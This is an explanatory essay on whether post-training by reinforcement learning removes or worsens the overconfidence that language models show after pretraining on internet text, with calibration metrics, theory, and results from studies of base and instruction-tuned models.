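# Whether reinforcement learning after pretraining can remove overconfidence learned from internet text

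## What overconfidence means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such a model is overconfident when its average confidence in its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The further training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Internet text tends to be assertive, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, remark that models trained only to predict text rarely express doubt. If models learned their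 overconfidence from that text, reinforcement learning might remove it, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results disagree. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. For the pretrained-only version of Qwen3 30B, the probabilities it assigned to the four options differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked the same model to write a percentage for each option, the average difference was about 40 points. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar gap in small models after instruction training. When asked only for a percentage, models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence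 more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, although their output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. A training method could therefore correct the percentages a model writes without changing its output probabilities, or the reverse.

### The training stages

Pretraining comes first. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The quantity it minimises is

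$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model that put 99% on the wrong continuation incurs a large loss. The product is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what this looks like with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into calendar facts and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which adds post-training (all the training after pretraining), gives his name and his dates in office and stops.

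Most of the human writing a language model is trained on comes from pretraining. For Olmo 3, a fully open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% as much. But the base model's training also includes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes as a mix of web pages and synthetic reasoning and instruction data. If an experiment uses such a base model to show what internet text alone teaches, the synthetic data contaminates its baseline.

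Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same prediction loss as pretraining but trains the model on questions with example answers. The loss usually counts only the tokens in the answers. People still write some of these examples, though a smaller share than they once did. By Lambert's account, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, called for about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. Phrasing habits that began with human writers can therefore reach a new model through the output of other models.

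Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) draws on human judgement more than human prose. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a rater would choose:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

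The language model then generates answers, and training moves it toward high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far their output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula contains no term for calibration, so any effect on confidence must come from the raters' preferences or from the optimisation itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

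Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the key, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess earns 1, and adding "I'm not sure" to a correct answer doesn't change the reward.

Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference training and RLVR, in that order. DeepSeek R1 had a short round of SFT, then large-scale RLVR, then more SFT, then a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Because the training stages vary so much, comparing a base model with the finished chat model measures only their combined effect and can't show which stage changed the model's confidence.

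### Calibration and three readings of confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the standard definition, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) set out for image and text classifiers, a model is perfectly calibrated if for every confidence level $p$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Overconfidence is one way to fail this test, and underconfidence is another. A model can also be too sure on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones, in which case its average confidence may match its accuracy even though it is badly calibrated.

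To apply the definition, researchers need to express a model's confidence as a number. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for doing this into three families, which use the model's probabilities, the consistency of its answers, or its own statement of how confident it is. The examples below use hypothetical confidence figures for a model that answers "1961" to the question "When was Barack Obama born?"

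The answer probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. If it is 0.62, some of the remaining 0.38 belongs to other wordings of the same answer, such as "August 4, 1961" and "He was born in 1961", and so does not represent doubt. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the same point with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter; Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that length does not lower the result.

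The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the prompt, so it means little unless the prompt is known. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five instruction-tuned models fixed across four datasets and varied only the prompt. The average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Compared with the models' accuracy, the probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

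Sampled agreement measures a model's confidence in an answer regardless of how the answer is worded. The researcher asks the same question repeatedly, say 20 times, with the model choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counts the replies that agree in meaning. If 17 replies mean 1961 and the other three give 1962 or 1955, the agreement is 0.85. This estimates the total probability of every wording that means 1961, so it can exceed the 0.62 for one particular string. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer before counting. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used sampling on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, with ten samples per question, because the method also works on commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities.

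Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how confident it is. One of the prompts from Tian and colleagues requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and the model might reply with 1961 and 0.95. Other prompts offer a scale of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which the researchers convert to numbers. The model generates the 0.95 token by token like any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the 0.62 or the 0.85. The way of asking also affects the result. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked about each of the four options separately, so the percentages for one question could add up to well over 100, and this may explain part of the 40-point gap for Qwen3.

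Most users never ask for a percentage. They see a plain assertion, such as "Barack Obama was born in 1961", with no "I think" in front of it, and have to infer the model's confidence from the tone. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured whether that tone was justified. They scored a reply's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, and compared it with agreement across 20 further samples from the model. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini models of the time expressed no uncertainty, even on questions where their samples contradicted one another. When asked to hedge, they sometimes did, but the hedges were only weakly related to the questions on which the samples disagreed. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful because it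 compares a model's wording with its own consistency and needs no answer key.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that users rely on stated confidence and hedging because they see only the text, while token probabilities matter for analysis and for systems with direct access to them. If this is right, a method that improves only the token probabilities does not solve the problem for users.

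### Scoring confidence

The usual scores need two inputs for each answer $i$: a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

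Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 39 are right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.25. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.17. In this example confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so the ECE equals average confidence (0.78) minus overall accuracy (0.61).

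ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable because researchers calculate them differently, so comparisons within one study are safer. Some researchers use 10 bins and others use 15. Tian and colleagues average squared gaps. Most studies score only the chosen answer, but Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score all four options of each question.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

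$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the 100 answers above is 0.274, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected penalty is smallest at $p = q$ and rises as $p$ moves away from $q$ in either direction.

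AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The example scores 0.55, so the model's confidence barely helps identify its mistakes.

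A model can reach an ECE of 0 by making its confidence reports uninformative, which matters for any claim to have removed overconfidence. If the same model reports 0.61, its average accuracy, on every answer, then all 100 answers fall into one bin, confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is 0. But the reports no longer distinguish one answer from another. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this kind of modification "absurd" and warns that it discards the information that safety-critical uses require. The table compares this change with a real improvement, in which the model keeps its two groups and lowers each group's confidence to the correct level.

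| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.17 | 0.274 | 0.55 |
| 0.61 on every answer | 0 | 0.238 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 on the 60 answers, 0.55 on the 40 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.55 |

The Brier score barely separates the last two rows, because the original model had little ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC does detect the constant report, but it can miss overconfidence. A model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even if half its answers are wrong and it is therefore grossly overconfident.

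Specialists disagree about whether ECE or AUROC deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias think the more serious problem is that confidence scores do not separate correct answers from wrong ones well enough, which ECE can hide. In the studies they review, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions also discards 52% of the correct answers. Judging whether training removes overconfidence requires both scores, because AUROC cannot detect inflated confidence and a fall in ECE may only mean that the model has learned to report its average accuracy as its confidence.

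### Three views of the cause

One view, close to that of Nakkiran and colleagues, is that pretraining leaves a model's probabilities fairly well calibrated and post-training creates the overconfidence. A second is that the model learns overconfidence from human writing, so its stated confidence imitates how people express certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention this possibility in reviewing earlier work. A third is that the choice of reward determines whether overconfidence stays, and that training can remove it by applying a proper scoring rule to the model's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this method.

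## The view that post-training creates the overconfidence

If pretraining taught models to be overconfident, base models should be overconfident, but on multiple-choice questions they mostly are not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September 2026 that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even where they improve accuracy. Almost all the evidence for this view concerns answer probabilities and agreement among sampled answers, not stated confidence. The base model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested was far worse calibrated in the percentages it wrote than in its answer probabilities.

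### Measurements from 2022 and 2023

The view began with tests of models that are now several generations old. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's pretrained-only models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on BIG Bench (a large collection of test tasks), on MMLU, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition of a few solved examples to the prompt.

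Even in this study, the base models' good calibration depended heavily on how the questions were presented. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Calibration was also poor when they showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true, without giving it solved examples.

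The same paper briefly tests a model after RLHF. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature change, to 2.5, largely corrected them on three tests. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a split of 0.89 to 0.11 into 0.70 to 0.30. RLHF had apparently inflated the model's confidence by a fairly uniform amount, and the information needed to correct it was still there. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can reverse.

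OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with two plots of GPT-4's calibration, before and after post-training. Both use the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D on the same subset of MMLU. GPT-4's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". OpenAI did not separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

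On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with similar probabilities. Any harm post-training does to calibration is therefore not the same for every model and subject. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interpreted OpenAI's plots more favorably, as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. It also pointed out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration in free text, which nobody had yet explained.

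### Why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities

Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, supplied an explanation in November 2025. It starts from the observation that a miscalibrated model is leaving an easy improvement unused. Suppose there is a group of questions on which a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, counting all wordings of that answer together, and the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by about 0.64 and rescale the total to 1. The favourite would then have 0.6, and everything else would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. On the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, the prediction loss goes up by $\ln(0.7/0.6)$. On the other 40% it goes down by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$. The average change is

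$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} - 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023$$

The loss falls, so training that minimises it should already have made the adjustment. Nothing remains to gain only when confidence equals accuracy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a shorter version of the same argument. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ before rescaling. If $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives the set and $p(A)$ is the share of training text that belongs to it, the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at $s=1$ is

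$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

This difference measures miscalibration. Unless it is zero, a small change of $s$ in one direction lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues note that their measure uses only one threshold and is weaker than ECE. Nakkiran and colleagues cover every confidence level. They also group answers by meaning so that the argument applies to free text.

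Their full argument has three steps, and they say how much of it they have proved. They do prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of the kind above would lower its loss there. Such an adjustment raises or lowers the probability of the model's most probable answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. The theorem holds for any rule for grouping answers, and an approximate version covers models that are nearly calibrated.

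The next step assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem establishes something similar in a more abstract setting, but nobody has proved the assumption for real language models. Training practice gives it some support. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point because they care about the number of errors rather than the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

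The remaining question is whether the adjustment is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, the model has to change the probability of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". If every reply beginning with "Paris" gives that answer, the model must multiply the probability of that opening by 0.64. If 70% of replies beginning with "The" do, the reduction is milder, and the model multiplies the probability of that opening by 0.75. So the model needs to estimate, as it writes, how likely its reply is to end in each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, a small added circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities. Their proof shows that the adjustment is simple to express, but not that training will discover it.

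Together, these steps imply a testable rule. A base model's sampled agreement should be calibrated on questions that resemble its training text, if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed. The model does not need to know which answer is right.

### What Nakkiran and colleagues found

They tested the rule in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (factual questions) and SimpleQA (harder factual questions). Every prompt included five solved examples in the style the researchers wanted: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

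For each question they drew 50 replies at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, and checked whether that answer was right. They summarised the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with a smoothed version of ECE.

The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the large ones, and there was no apparent relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error. A weak model can be well calibrated because its sampled answers vary on the questions it gets wrong.

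They also predicted that post-training could break this calibration. The theory gives a reason to expect calibration from models trained with the prediction loss, which is used in pretraining and SFT. That reason doesn't apply to RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though models trained with those methods could still be calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence.

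Because those models had been through several stages, the most informative comparison is a smaller one between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This places the damage after SFT, as the theory suggests. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the stage it isolates is DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers. The claim in the paper's abstract that reinforcement learning "systematically" breaks calibration goes further than this comparison can support.

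The third prediction was that reasoning would break calibration even in base models, because a model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. This happened on the mathematics problems, but the base models that reasoned were underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory therefore does not guarantee that reasoning models, base or otherwise, will be calibrated.

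The researchers also tested the mechanism directly by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. They ran this test on GSM8K for each of the three reply styles. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor only with the reasoning prompts and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This is a correlation across 15 cases on one dataset, but the theory predicts it, and a general tendency of base models toward modest confidence would not explain it.

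### Why maximising reward sharpens answers

A reward for being right treats probabilities very differently from the prediction loss. Imagine many questions that a model cannot tell apart, on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%. If the model says A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

A model that says A 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always says A gets 0.70. The reward rises linearly with $p$, the probability of saying A, up to $p=1$, so training that maximises it keeps increasing $p$. The prediction loss, however, is lowest at $p=0.7$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

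| Probability of saying A | Expected reward | Expected prediction loss | Confidence minus accuracy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.30 |

Answer A is right 70% of the time in every row. The model has learned nothing new about the questions, but the probability it gives answer A has gone from calibrated to 30 points too high. The change also helps anyone who reads a single reply, because the reply's chance of being right has risen from 58% to 70%.

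The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this without removing it. If the model starts at 0.7, the objective given in the first section is highest where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

$p$ settles at about 0.78 with $\beta = 1$ and at about 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. Only a penalty strong enough to suppress most of the learning would keep the original calibration.

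Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a general version of this argument about common reinforcement learning methods. Each update shifts probability towards answers that scored better than average, so even a slight advantage, repeated over many updates, can bring an answer's probability close to 1. DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one always lowers DPO's loss. The incentive to widen the gap weakens as it grows but never reaches zero, even when the pair concerns a fact the model does not know. They add that human raters tend to prefer assertive answers, which would also increase overconfidence.

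### How large the effect is

Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher. The base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the instruction-tuned versions gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 while accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, so up to 0.10 of the rise in ECE could reflect more wrong answers rather than more confidence.

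Part of the effect comes from the chat template, the standard formatting that wraps a user's message. To measure that part, Huang and colleagues also gave three instruction-tuned models the plain prompts used for the base models. The table shows how many near-certain errors the models made.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
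| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase in near-certain errors. Their counts support this only for Mistral, and only narrowly, because removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The size of the increase also varies between comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, this comparison gives a tenfold increase, while the main comparison, which has different counts for both versions, gives a 35-fold increase. Still, with identical prompts, every instruction-tuned model made at least four times as many near-certain errors as its base model.

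A deliberate stress test measured the effect of more DPO training by running Mistral-7B through the same data ten times. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137 after the tenth. ECE climbed throughout, from 0.282 to 0.410, and accuracy dropped by almost five points. DPO did not cause the same runaway growth on Qwen3-8B, so the pressure in the formula does not always produce overconfidence in practice.

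Xie and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of training methods. They trained three copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on classification tasks, and as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct on the other tasks.

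| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues report in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but in their results only DPO lowered AUROC, and ECE fell slightly under both, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment cannot show what a first round of reinforcement learning does to a calibrated model. More reward training left most of the existing calibration error in place, while SFT, which uses a prediction loss, removed most of it. However, SFT had an advantage that ordinary instruction data would not provide, because its training data included judgements of whether answers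 were correct, which is close to what the test measured.

### Choosing an answer and believing it

A serious objection is that none of this is overconfidence. In the 70/30 case, a model can always answer A without treating A as certain, because it has to give an answer and A is the best one. A doctor who thinks one diagnosis is 70% likely does not name a different illness to three patients in ten. In a base model, the probability of producing an answer is also an estimate of how likely that answer is, because the model was trained to match a distribution. After reward training, that probability describes a policy for choosing answers, so it may be a mistake to read it as a belief, as is easy to do with the GPT-4 plots.

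Some knowledge of the odds evidently survived RLHF, even in models whose answer probabilities no longer showed it. The temperature adjustment by Kadavath and colleagues would have failed if RLHF had erased the differences between likely and unlikely answers. Tian and colleagues found that when models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated their confidence in words, it was generally better calibrated than their token probabilities. Their best method, which had the model propose several answers before rating them and then applied a temperature correction, often cut ECE by more than half.

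Xie and colleagues found a pattern in yes/no questions that also fits this view. Their starting model's confidence that an answer was correct was usually close to 0 or 1. It was below 0.1 on 25% of trivia questions and below 0.9 on about 31%, so only about 6% fell in between. After further training with GRPO or DPO, the jump from low to high confidence on these questions came where accuracy was near 50%, which is where a model rewarded for correct yes/no answers should switch from "No" to "Yes". Asking a model whether it is right doesn't avoid the problem if training has also sharpened its choice of "Yes".

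Huang and colleagues report what looks like a more permanent loss. They measured how widely a model's sampled answers varied in meaning. This spread separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned models, barely better than chance. In 68% of the near-certain errors, repeated samples gave the same false answer. But a model that always gives its most probable answer would produce this result however uncertain it was, because its samples would agree on every question. The samples alone therefore cannot show whether the model has lost the information about its uncertainty or still has it but no longer reveals it through varied answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to favour the second possibility, at least for reasoning models. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before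 it began to reason, but after it had written out its reasoning, its confidence was the best predictor, among the methods compared, of which attempts were right.

Whether or not the objection is right, a system that uses answer probabilities to catch errors will fail after reward training. But if reward training mostly changes how a model chooses among answers, the knowledge needed for well-calibrated confidence may still be available to a later stage of training. The objection also makes the base model's calibration less impressive, because it exists only across many samples. A person who reads one reply sees A stated without qualification or, three times in ten, B stated the same way.

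Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between replies correctly indicated that the model lacked this information, but no single reply gave any sign of that. Their theory implies that calibrated base models have to make errors like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct.

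### Calibrated to what people write

The prediction loss trains a model to match text, and the argument for calibration relies on the answers in that text being correct. That assumption is harmless for most trivia but fails for common misconceptions. If 80% of the passages that complete a certain sentence repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. The model then predicts the text with perfect calibration but is 80% confident in something false. More data of the same kind would not correct the error. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement describes the training data as containing correct and incorrect solutions to math problems and statements that contradict one another.

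Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit and say they would not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues had found large base models well calibrated on the dataset, but in a format that showed all the options, including the true one. Showing the true answer next to the myth may be enough to make the model answer a test question rather than continue a familiar phrase.

Post-training can help on this kind of question. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and the large improvement came after RLHF. For instance, the finished model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained the test questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the gain counts against the simple view that pretraining produces sound confidence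 and reinforcement learning corrupts it. A base model's probabilities are a good guide to the truth only when how often an answer appears in human writing roughly matches how likely it is to be right.

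## The view that the habit is inherited from human writing

The prediction loss applies to every token of the training text, including the words people use to say how sure they are. It pushes the probabilities a base model assigns to answers toward calibration, but it also trains the model to express confidence the way human writers do. If people who attach a percentage to a claim write 95% four times in ten, the loss is lowest when the model does the same. The text shows how sure the writers were of their own claims, but it contains no information about how often the model would be right.

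A model that copies the confident tone of internet text can be overconfident even if the writers were not. People who can't answer a question on a forum mostly don't reply, so the people who do may be right to sound sure. A chat model replies to everyone, so if it learned its tone from people who knew the answer, it will sound just as sure on questions those people would not have answered.

The confidence percentages that models write seem to come from human writing. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gave high confidence on almost every question, mostly in multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. It suggests that the models were imitating human speech. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3 wrote badly calibrated percentages even before any reward training.

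### Certainty and doubt in the training text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, studied how models react to phrases that express certainty, express doubt or name a source, and then looked for the cause in the training data. They inserted each of 50 such phrases, including "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", between a trivia question and the model's answer.

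Over four sets of questions, GPT-3 averaged 40% accuracy after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. On TriviaQA, "I'm certain it's" led to 42% accuracy and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" to 56%. If models associated certainty with knowledge, the confident phrases should not have lowered accuracy. Post-training cannot explain the result, because this was the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction on TriviaQA, with 79% accuracy after phrases of certainty and 82% after phrases of doubt.

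Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large open collection of pretraining text. They counted occurrences of two phrases expressing certainty and two expressing doubt in the part that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
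| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

On Stack Exchange, people asking for help used phrases expressing certainty more than twice as often as people answering. In the answers, phrases expressing doubt were about four times as common as phrases expressing certainty. A chat model's job is much closer to answering than to asking, and a model that copied these answers would hedge a lot. This counts against the view that models copy their overconfidence from the internet.

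People often write "I'm sure" or "I think" for reasons that have little to do with how confident they are. In a sample of posts, Zhou and colleagues found 34 uses of "I'm sure" in questions where the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, they found 25 uses of "I think" that were polite instructions or corrections. A model that learns these patterns learns social conventions along with degrees of belief, and the text has no labels to distinguish them.

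The counts cover only four phrases on one network of sites, and most factual claims anywhere, such as "the capital is Paris", contain no such phrase. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, point out that users rely on a model's plain statements even more than on statements with an explicit phrase of certainty. Internet text could therefore teach an overconfident style through plain statements, while its explicit phrases express doubt more often than certainty. Whether it does depends on how often the plain statements are wrong, which can't be learned by counting phrases like "I'm sure".

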